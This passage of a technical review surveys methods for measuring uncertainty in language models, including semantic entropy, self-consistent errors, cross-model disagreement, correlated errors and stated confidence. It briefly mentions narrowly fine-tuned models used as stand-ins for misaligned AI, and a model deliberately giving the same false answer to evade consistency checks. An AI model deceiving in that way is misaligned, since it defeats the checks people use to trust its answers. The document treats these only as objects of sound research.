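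Adding a neutral option is a simple test of indifference. When another group added one, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. That is consistent with indifference, but post-training may also have taught the model to avoid ranking nationalities, even if it would otherwise favour some.

### Slips in long reasoning

A model may know how to do every step of a calculation and still make occasional mistakes. If each step has a 2% chance of a slip, a 10-step solution has no slips 82% of the time, but a 50-step solution only 36% of the time. Voting across samples can correct these slips if the wrong answers differ from one another, as they did for base models on GSM8K. If the model doesn't know how to solve the problem, the samples may not include a right answer.

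### Why sample counts can't identify the cause

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that no formula based only on the answer distribution can separate ignorance from multiple correct answers. They compare the model's distribution *p* with a true distribution *p*\* over the correct answers:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(p^*, p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

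CE is the cross-entropy, and the last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the truth. Suppose a model splits its samples evenly between two answers. The divergence is zero if both answers are correct and equally likely, and ln 2 (0.69 nats) if only one is correct, even though the samples are the same. The general theorem is that for any distribution over *K* classes, one possible truth makes the divergence zero and another makes it at least log *K*.

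If every question has exactly one right answer, high entropy implies ignorance in this sense. When no answer has a probability above 0.5, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.5, so the divergence is at least 0.69. Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on the model being accurate on average. This helps explain why semantic entropy does well on trivia.

### Showing the model an earlier answer

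To separate the causes, a method needs more information than one set of samples contains. Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting in 2024, which Sharma and David describe and adapt to code. The researcher puts the model's earlier answers into the prompt and asks the question again. If the next answer depends strongly on the earlier ones, the method treats this as a sign of ignorance. For two answers, the dependence is their mutual information:

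$$I(Y_1;Y_2) = \sum_{a,b} p(a)\,p(b \mid a)\,\log\frac{p(b \mid a)}{p(b)}$$

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability that the first answer is *a*, *p*(*b*|*a*) is the probability of answering *b* when the prompt contains *a*, and *p*(*b*) is the overall probability that the second answer is *b*. The method assumes that correct answers to a question are independent. One person's answer of "heat" doesn't make "heat" any more or less correct as the next person's answer, so any dependence must come from the model.

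A model might split evenly between two answers when first asked, then be asked again with its first answer in the prompt. If it knows that both answers are valid and ignores the one in the prompt, its second answer is also split evenly, and the mutual information between the first and second answers is zero. If it is guessing and repeats the answer in the prompt 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.37 nats.

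The assumption is about correct answers, but the test also requires that the answers of a model that knows them not depend on an answer already in the prompt. A model that knows the fire triangle might respond to "heat" in the prompt by naming one of the other two components. If it always does this, its mutual information is ln 1.5, or 0.41 nats, which is higher than the guesser's. A model may also follow a false statement in the prompt even when it knows the correct answer. Tomov and colleagues cite research on such conflicts and call the method's assumptions unrealistic. Mutual information is also zero for a model that always repeats one wrong answer.

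The tests of iterative prompting covered six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of a concordance score. This score is the probability that a method correctly ranks two questions by how far the model is from the truth. A method that guesses at random would score 0.5.

| Method | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA (several answers) | AmbigQA (one or several) |
|---|---|---|---|
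| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |

A method designed for multiple answers did no better than one that ignores the problem.

However, these scores depend on a debatable standard. Tomov and colleagues estimate the true distribution from how often each fact appears in Wikipedia, which gives 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. A model that always answers "heat" is then about 1.9 nats from that distribution, although a user who wanted one component would get a right answer every time. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that models approach these frequencies, even with unlimited data. *Why Don't You Know?* counts any valid answer as correct, and under that standard semantic entropy performs worse but remains useful.

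Disagreement among samples may become a less reliable sign of ignorance as models improve. On MAQA, the concordance of semantic entropy fell from 0.69 for Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to 0.52 for the version with 27 billion. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often give varied answers because they don't know any of the correct ones, so their entropy still reflects ignorance.

### Clarifying the question

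A different approach changes the question. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) has a model write several clarified versions, answers each one and compares the results. The part of the uncertainty that comes from ambiguity is

$$A(x) = H(Y \mid x) - E_c\big[H(Y \mid x, c)\big]$$

The first term is the entropy of the answers pooled over all clarifications *c*, and the second is the average entropy that remains after the question is clarified. Suppose there is one clarification for each Jungle Book film. If a model gives the correct name for each film, its pooled entropy is 0.69 nats and its entropy after clarification is zero, so all of the pooled entropy comes from ambiguity in the question. If it instead guesses evenly between the two names for either film, the entropy is 0.69 nats both before and after clarification, and none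 of it is due to ambiguity.

Nahum and colleagues show how comparing a model's answers to different clarifications of a question can underestimate or overestimate ambiguity. A model that knows only the 2016 film may answer Johansson for both versions, which makes the question appear unambiguous. Two clarifications with the same meaning may also get different answers because models are sensitive to wording, which makes the question appear more ambiguous than it is. Their alternative groups the clarifications by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, without generating answers. Averaged over three benchmarks, this raised the AUROC for detecting ambiguous inputs from 0.609 to 0.633 and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens, but neither score is far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

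Tang and colleagues want to know which answers a particular model can reach. Their method asks the model several times to list all plausible answers. For each answer, the model writes a clarified question that should lead to it, then answers that question several times. The method keeps the answer if it is the most common result and its share of the results passes a threshold. This method recovered the set of answers best in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. It would also keep a wrong answer that the model firmly associates with the clarified question, because it checks only whether the model gives the same answer again.

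*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) has a second model read the answers and attribute their disagreement to an unclear question, missing knowledge or both. Clarifying the question greatly reduced the uncertainty in cases labelled as ambiguous but had little effect in those labelled as missing knowledge, which suggests that the labels are informative. Tomov and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out judging the cause this way, because the second model uses the content of the answers and its own knowledge, not just how often each answer appears.

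*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines an uncertainty score with a classifier's estimate of how likely the question is to be ambiguous. One of its example questions has two valid answers, 256 if it means all the levels of a video game and 21 if it means only those before the difficulty stops rising. The classifier's graded estimates seemed more useful for predicting errors than yes-or-no labels.

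### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether advanced models will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting erratically. They split a model's error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from that average. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that is variance:

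$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i (\text{Bias}_i^2 + \text{Variance}_i)}$$

The sums run over questions. For multiple-choice questions, the split is

$$E\big[\mathrm{CE}(y,f)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(y \,\|\, \bar f) + E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar f \,\|\, f)\big]$$

where *y* puts all its probability on the right option, *f* is the distribution given by one sample, and *f̄* is the geometric mean of the samples, rescaled to sum to one.

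The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples of each. For the science and knowledge questions, they varied the worked examples in the prompt, taking three samples with each of ten sets. The variance on those questions therefore includes the effect of changing the prompt as well as disagreement among samples from the same prompt.

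In every task, the models' errors were more inconsistent on questions that took longer reasoning or more actions. Such questions are also harder, so the researchers compared samples of the same question. Samples with longer-than-median reasoning had clearly more inconsistent errors, but differed little in accuracy. Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily cause the inconsistency, since a model may write more when an attempt is already going badly. Giving models a larger reasoning budget made most of them slightly less inconsistent.

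With 320 samples per science question from OpenAI's o4-mini, averaging answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number averaged and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. This supports treating some of the disagreement among the samples as slips that a vote could correct. Voting is often impossible when a model acts in the world, because it can't undo an action and try again.

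The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was very noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence for this is limited, because they didn't investigate the mechanism and they used tasks with clear targets, where they believe training had not rewarded the wrong thing. Where training has rewarded the wrong thing, they expect bias from badly specified goals to dominate.

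### A dispute over the measure

Graham and colleagues argue that error-incoherence counts nearly all error as variance whenever the most common answer is right. In the standard format, the option a sample picks gets a probability of almost 1, and the others get about 10<sup>−12</sup> to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If eight of nine samples choose A and one chooses B, the geometric mean gives B less than a billionth of the probability, so the average answer is almost exactly A. If A is correct, the bias is close to zero and the wrong sample's error counts almost entirely as variance.

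Let *p<sub>g</sub>* be the share of samples with the right answer and *p<sub>m</sub>* the share with the most common one. For a single question, the measure is then approximately

$$\frac{1-p_m}{1-p_g}$$

Graham and colleagues ran the original code on invented votes for a three-option question:

| Votes for right answer | Votes for the two wrong answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 0 | 0.125 |
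| 3 | 3, 3 | 0.940 |
| 4 | 3, 2 | 0.997 |
| 8 | 1, 0 | 1.000 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine has a higher error-incoherence than one that answers evenly at random.

Error-incoherence, the share of a model's errors that depart from its usual answer, can make a better model look worse. Suppose a small model gives the same wrong answer every time on 50 questions and is right in 80% of samples on 50 others. If it answers each question once, it makes about 60 errors, of which about 10 are departures from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is about 0.17. A larger model always gets the first 50 right and is right in 90% of samples on the rest. It departs from its usual answer half as often, but its error-incoherence is 1 because all its remaining errors are departures.

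Whether this is a flaw depends on what the measure is used to show. Hägele and colleagues define it as a share of error and note that it can rise while total error falls. In the example, the larger model has no consistent errors left, but it would be wrong to conclude that larger models contradict themselves more. Graham and colleagues measured self-contradiction directly on the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, using answer entropy, how often two samples disagree, and two other measures. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three open families.

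Their reanalysis covers model size, not reasoning length. The finding on reasoning length also seems less vulnerable. The measure tends to rise with accuracy, but the models were less accurate on the questions that took longer reasoning.

### Contradictions on clear questions

Graham and colleagues also wrote 175 short questions designed to exclude ambiguity and indifference. Each has either high stakes or an obvious desirable answer. One example is whether it is fine to drive home after four beers in two hours. Models can answer freely, so a model that consistently treats a question as unclear can answer that way without contradicting itself. They drew 20 samples per question and had Claude Opus 4.8 group them into incompatible positions, meaning positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. They then computed the entropy of the groups.

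Sixteen OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, had an average entropy of 0.06 nats over the positions their samples took. The average would be about the same if one sample in 20 differed from the rest on three questions in ten and all the samples agreed on the other questions. Depending on the model, all 20 samples took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

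Models fine-tuned on narrow data had average entropies 0.10 to 0.85 nats higher. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code reached 0.89, about the same as if its answers had split 6/3/1 on every question. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 always took the same position. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI, which makes less sense if the models have no stable character to study. For models trained on politically slanted economics answers, mixing in an equal amount of harmless data brought the entropy back to normal, though only a few trials tested this.

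A smaller test used 20 factual questions, worded neutrally and with two irrelevant additions, such as a promised tip or a threat. Where the answers varied noticeably, most of the variation was among samples with the same wording, not between wordings.

Graham and colleagues have no independent test showing that their questions are free of ambiguity and indifference. They also admit that their idea of an obvious answer largely matches what post-training teaches, which may favour the commercial models. The judge is one of the 16 models, although a smaller Claude model agreed with it in 92% of cases on whether a set of answers contained one position or several. Three of the fine-tuned models also became worse at arithmetic word problems, so some of their contradictions may reflect a general loss of ability.

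A low score doesn't show that a model is consistent elsewhere, and 20 samples can miss rare contradictions. The commercial models that had reasoning modes ran with them off or at a low setting, so their result of 0.06 nats doesn't conflict with the finding by Hägele and colleagues that errors become less consistent over long reasoning.

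## When every sample gives the same wrong answer

Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of what a model usually answers, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one wrong answer 60% of the time, and many other answers the remaining 10%. In a vote, the right answer beats that wrong answer 18% of the time with 5 samples, 8% with 15 and about 1% with 50.

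These samples at least give a warning, because the most common answer's share settles near 0.6 and 15 samples almost never all agree. The warning disappears when a wrong answer has nearly all the probability, which happens even in a perfectly calibrated model. If such a model's top answer has a probability of 0.98 on each of 1,000 questions, about 20 of the top answers are wrong. Whether the top answer is right or wrong, the chance that all 15 samples give it is 0.98<sup>15</sup>, or 74%. So on about 15 questions every sample gives the same wrong answer, and agreement can't separate these from the roughly 724 questions where every sample gives the right one.

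Only 2% of this model's unanimous answers are wrong, but real models can do far worse on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed samples that 53 students drew from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models, 50 for each question. On questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, when at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed on an option, that option was wrong 48% of the time.

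On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who tested gpt-4.1 found it confidently wrong, even though the students had written their own prompts. The model answered without writing out a chain of thought. Asking the smaller gpt-4.1-mini for one lowered the error rate among its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. Ding cautions that a minority of the questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled, which makes the models look worse than they are.

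### Self-consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, precisely define this kind of failure. They check a model's greedy answer against a reference and draw 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 without truncation. A wrong greedy answer is a self-consistent error if all 15 samples match its meaning, according to an entailment classifier. They call every other wrong answer an inconsistent error.

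Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends on the sampling temperature. If a model gives two single-token answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at *T* = 1, the chance that 15 samples all give the first answer is 21% at that temperature and 83% at *T* = 0.5. The definition therefore includes some errors that the model would not repeat every time at *T* = 1.

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine instruct models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Mistakes in the answer key may contribute to this pattern, because when the key is wrong, a model of any size that consistently gives the true answer is counted as making a self-consistent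 error. The models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

If the trend holds, sample agreement will become less useful as models improve. Its AUROC over all errors is the average of its AUROCs on inconsistent and self-consistent errors, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.9 on inconsistent errors and 0.5 on self-consistent ones. Its overall AUROC is 0.8 when a quarter of the errors are self-consistent and 0.7 when half of them are.

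### How well detectors find these errors

Tan and colleagues tested several detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and question set, they built two test sets with the same numbers of right and wrong answers. All the wrong answers were self-consistent in one set and inconsistent in the other. The table gives the range of AUROCs.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
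|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Most of the drop for semantic entropy follows from the definition of these errors. When all of a model's samples agree on a wrong answer, their count-based entropy is zero, so a right answer can at best tie with it. If 90% of the right answers also have zero entropy, each tie counts as half a win and the other 10% count as losses, so the AUROC is 0.45. The few values above 0.5 may arise because the entropy was calculated from ten samples and the errors were defined using fifteen. The high scores on inconsistent errors also follow partly from the definition, since the only wrong answers in that test set are ones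 on which the samples are known to differ.

P(True) and the probes don't count how often samples agree, so they don't have to fail when all the samples agree. Both still did worse on self-consistent errors, so these errors are harder to detect even for methods that don't rely on sampling. But the probes stayed well above 0.5, so the model's internal states still hold some information about errors that agreement can't reveal.

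### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it answers correctly in other circumstances. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave that answer all six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. The prompt for this test contained three example questions.

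Some answers changed from right to wrong when the same questions followed a different introduction. One introduction read like a child's request for help with a school project. The other described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a test, and it contained deliberate spelling mistakes. Neither included false information about the answers.

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the second most likely one, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they found the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the confident side of the threshold, depending on the model, the introduction and the measure.

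Such errors are rare. After the child's introduction, the base version of Mistral-7B gave wrong answers to 691 of the roughly 19,600 TriviaQA questions on which it had passed the knowledge test. About a fifth of these errors, or roughly 0.7% of the questions, counted as confident, but the threshold was a first-token probability of only 0.5. The label fits the instruct version better, because about a fifth of its errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

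The confident errors don't look random. Of the questions that the base model got confidently wrong after at least one of the two introductions, it got 28% confidently wrong after both. Randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 5%.

Some of the published examples are convincing. The instruct version of Mistral named J. K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book, with a probability of 0.99, although it had earlier named Scholastic. Others may not be errors. When asked who played the mother in Lost in Space, a model switched from June Lockhart, who played her in the 1960s series, to Molly Parker, who did in the remake. Another model switched from "biodiversity" to "species richness" when asked for the measure of how many species live in an area, and the second answer is arguably better. Grading by exact match against one reference makes such cases likely. Simhi and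 colleagues' filters removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors, but not these two.

*HACK*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, sorts wrong answers by whether the model knows the right one and how certain it is:

| | Low certainty | High certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows the right answer** | Hesitation | Certainty misalignment |
| **Doesn't know it** | Informed hedging | Uninformed guess |

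Self-consistent errors belong in the right-hand column, but counting samples can't determine the row. *HACK* uses the same test of six answers. Only 3% to 5% of the questions got a mix of right and wrong answers, so nearly every question fell clearly into one row. Even a prompt to be truthful and meticulously accurate could cause an error, as when Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from polar bear to Arctic fox. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were confident.

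The paper also checks the knowledge labels by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal states while it answers. The vector points from the average state for wrong answers toward the average state for right ones. If steering works by bringing out knowledge the model already has, it should help more on questions in the top row. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of the other errors. The difference supports the labels, although steering failed on most errors of both kinds. The "doesn't know" label is less secure, because a model may encode an answer that none of six attempts produces.

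### Why a model repeats a wrong answer

A self-consistent error occurs only when the model's most likely answer is wrong and has nearly all the probability. Most of the proposed causes explain why the most likely answer is wrong. Post-training mainly explains why the other answers have so little probability.

Farquhar and colleagues name common misconceptions in the training data as a cause of consistent errors, but neither they nor Tan and colleagues tested this. Some indirect support comes from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that targets misconceptions, where voting lowered the accuracy of every model that Karouzos and colleagues tested. But misconceptions probably don't explain most self-consistent errors on trivia and science questions. Llama-3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. A falsehood that is common on the web should have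 been in both models' training data, though the larger model may have learned to reject it.

Faulty sources could explain errors that only one model makes. If a fact appears in just a few documents and one of them is wrong, a model may learn the false version. This would fit the low overlap, but neither paper traces an error to a document.

The evidence that prompts cause such errors is stronger, because Simhi and colleagues produced these errors by changing the prompt while keeping the model and the question the same. The wrong answers are often closely associated with the question. For example, when the prompt changed, one model's answer to who wrote the song "The Climb" switched from a songwriter to the singer, Miley Cyrus. The experiments show that the wording can trigger such an answer, but not how this happens inside the network.

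Ding found a simpler effect in multiple-choice questions, where models' answers depend partly on the order of the options. When Ding reordered the options of 48 GPQA questions, gpt-4.1's most common answer had the same content as before on only 56% of them, and gpt-4.1-mini's on 35%. Both models answered "D" in about 15% of cases, whichever option was there, compared with the 25% expected if position didn't matter. Part of the agreement between samples on such tests therefore comes from an option's position rather than its content.

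In longer texts, the model's own earlier words can act as such a prompt. Once a model has falsely written that someone studied in Vienna, every sample of the next sentence starts from that claim, so the samples may agree on further false details. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tested four Qwen3 models and compared the first fabrication in a run with those that directly followed it. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower on the later fabrications, which were nearly four times as common. The lower entropy fits this explanation, but the first and later claims may differ in other ways, such as how many plausible alternatives they have.

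Post-training can turn a moderate preference for a wrong answer into near certainty. This happens, for example, when a model is rewarded for correct answers but can't tell which of two answers is right. The higher first-token probabilities in the instruct version of Mistral are consistent with this. In Ding's data, gpt-4.1 was more consistent than gpt-4.1-mini without being more accurate, but the models differ in other ways, so post-training may not be the cause. Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors only in instruct models, so their results don't show how many of these errors the base models would have made.

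### Comparing a model with others

If two models repeat different wrong answers, comparing them exposes an error that neither model's own samples would reveal. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this into a score that needs only the models' text. Let *s*<sub>self</sub> be the average similarity between two samples from the model under test, and *s*<sub>cross</sub> the average similarity between one of its samples and one from another model. Then

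$$\underbrace{1 - s_{\text{cross}}}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{(1 - s_{\text{self}})}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{(s_{\text{self}} - s_{\text{cross}})}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Suppose a model always answers 1962. Of four other models, one also always answers 1962, and the other three always give different years. If similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is 0.75. A model that splits its answers evenly between two years has an aleatoric part of 0.5. If the other models split the same way, its epistemic part is zero.

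The model's agreement with itself cancels out of the total, which depends only on how similar its answers are to the comparison models' answers. Self-consistency therefore doesn't distort the total, but a model that is right can get a worse total when the others are wrong.

The main tests used five instruct models from different companies, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To keep the number of samples equal, Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten samples from one model with two from each of the five. Averaged over the models, total uncertainty had a higher AUROC than its aleatoric part alone on all ten tasks. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

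The epistemic part separated right from wrong answers best where the model's own samples agreed most. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty, where semantic entropy is least useful, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic scores than right ones.

The gain in accuracy was smaller than the AUROCs might suggest. If the models declined the most uncertain fifth of the HotpotQA questions, their accuracy on the rest was 69.2% using total uncertainty and 66.2% using only the aleatoric part. On TriviaQA, the figures were 70.2% and 69.0%.

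The method works best when a question has one right answer and the models make different mistakes. If there are many good answers, as with summaries, models can differ without any of them being wrong. The gain was also small on TruthfulQA. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to there being several valid answers or several ways to word one, but misconceptions shared by the models would also keep the gain small.

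Tan and colleagues give the first model's answer to a second model, train a probe on the second model's internal states, and combine its output with that of a probe on the first model. When they trained and tested on the same question set, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. This requires one pass through the second model and no extra samples.

Much of this gain may come from the second model knowing more. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers on SciQ, a probe on the model itself had an AUROC of 0.825, while a probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone had 0.874. Combining them added only 0.005. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's probe. But two models with only 3 billion parameters also helped when each was combined with the original probe, raising the AUROC to 0.836 and 0.845, so a second model can also help by being different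 from the first.

### Errors that models share

Comparing models' answers doesn't expose a mistake they all make, and several studies have found that shared mistakes are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

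Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Random choice is a low bar for judging this similarity, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But a plausible wrong option could lead several models to the same error.

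The 60% figure is compatible with the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found because the two measure different things. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, where they had just three wrong options to choose from. The 9.6% figure is the share of one model's self-consistent errors that another model repeated in open-ended answers, and the other model may have avoided most of those errors altogether. If a second model also gets 30% of the questions the first model missed wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it repeats 18% of the first model's errors. A second model can therefore catch many of the first model's errors even if the two often give the same answer when both are wrong.

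Sometimes adding more models doesn't help. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects. All of the models were wrong on 160 questions. On one question all 37 gave the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. Some of these questions may have mistakes in the answer key.

Models from different companies can also share confident errors. Ding compared gpt-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same option in 10 of 14 cases (71%), compared with the 38% expected from how often each model picks each letter. gpt-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 6 of 12 cases, which may be chance. On average, at least 70% of each model's own samples agreed on the shared wrong answers, so neither sampling nor a second model would have given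 much warning.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept fractions *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of all false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

$$FA = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

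Here *σ<sub>i</sub>* is the standard deviation of model *i*'s errors, with an error counted as 1 and no error as 0. If each model accepts 20% of the false claims and their errors are independent, the share that both accept is 4%. That share rises to 9.8% with a correlation of 0.36, and to 8.2% with a correlation of 0.26. A partner with less similar errors therefore helps a little, but if that partner accepts 25% of the false claims, the share is 9.5% even at the lower correlation.

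Gorbett and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 15 open models from five families. The correlations of 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families are their averages when one type of probe judged each claim. With that probe, the rate of false agreement was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another type of probe, it was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). These results suggest choosing a second model mainly for its accuracy, and only then for being from a different family.

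Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. If they both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one. The check detects 6 of the 10 shared errors.

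### Do these methods only measure consistency?

Chen and colleagues argue that most methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty are a form of unsupervised clustering, so they measure internal consistency rather than truth. Neither semantic entropy nor the graph-based scores use any information about which answers are right.

When a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, grouping the samples better cannot reveal the error. If two questions produce the same pattern of agreement but the model is right about only one, any formula that uses only this pattern must score them equally. This would also be true if a model deliberately gave the same false answer in every sample.

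The argument is weaker for P(True), which Chen and colleagues also describe as clustering. They show that a model's internal states form separate regions for answers with high and low P(True). But the model computes P(True) from its internal states, so we should expect some separation, and this separation doesn't show that the regions are unrelated to correctness. P(True) still had an AUROC above 0.5 on self-consistent errors in all eight combinations of model and question set that Tan and colleagues tested.

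Farquhar and colleagues proposed semantic entropy only for detecting arbitrary errors, and wrote that it doesn't guarantee factuality. The argument therefore counts against treating low entropy as proof that an answer is true, but not against the method as they proposed it. Agreement can't prove that any single answer is correct, but across many questions it often predicts correctness, partly because pretraining tends to calibrate base models.

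Chen and colleagues exempt ensembles of separately trained models from their criticism, because these measure disagreement between models rather than consistency within one. But an ensemble doesn't check its answers against the truth either, so if all its members repeat the same error, its score will miss it too. Chen and colleagues prefer remedies that use outside information, such as checking individual facts against evidence or training a probe on graded answers. Graded answers help with self-consistent errors, but the probes that Tan and colleagues trained on one question set and tested on the other had AUROCs of only 0.69 to 0.79.

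## Asking the model how sure it is

Asking a model whether its answer is correct can reveal errors that comparing samples misses. P(True), for example, did better than guessing on self-consistent errors, where semantic entropy fails. Asking also takes less compute, because it adds only a few tokens or one short request, while semantic entropy usually needs ten complete answers. But the reply comes from the same model and can be wrong like any other output.

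### Ways to ask

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to "True" when it judges a proposed answer. If the model assigns 0.72 to "True" and 0.08 to "False", dividing 0.72 by their sum gives a P(True) of 0.9. The paper reported encouraging calibration for large models, and better results when the model saw several of its own samples before judging.

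P(True) needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The other methods in the table need only text.

| Method | What the prompt asks for | Example of a reply |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | A judgement of one proposed answer | Probability of "True": 0.9 |
| Number | A percentage, with the answer or after it | "82%" |
| Category | One phrase from an ordered list | "Almost certain" |
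| Distribution | Several answers with probabilities that sum to one | "Fincher 0.70, Scott 0.15, none of these 0.15" |
| Hedging | An ordinary answer, sometimes with a request to express doubt | "It was probably David Fincher" |

A category stands for a range of probabilities, and researchers usually convert it to the midpoint. Hedges are harder to convert, and *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists three ways to do it: assigning a fixed value to each hedge, learning the values from questions with known answers, or having a second model judge the hedge in context.

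People don't read hedges as exact values either. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked speakers of seven languages how confident an AI model seemed in its answer, based on its wording. English speakers gave ranges averaging 23 percentage points wide. Compared with speakers of the other languages, Italian and Hindi speakers attributed more confidence to the weakest phrases, and Japanese speakers attributed less to the strongest ones.

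*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that models trained on human preferences could state confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2023) compared many ways of asking models for their confidence and found persistent miscalibration. These findings are compatible because post-training often damages the calibration of token probabilities, so stated confidence can be better calibrated than those probabilities and still be poorly calibrated.

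### Where the stated number comes from

A model samples its stated confidence like any other text. If, after "Confidence:", the token "90" has probability 0.5, "95" has 0.3 and "60" has 0.2, the model will state 60% in about one sample in five. The stated number need not match how often the model gives the answer it is rating.

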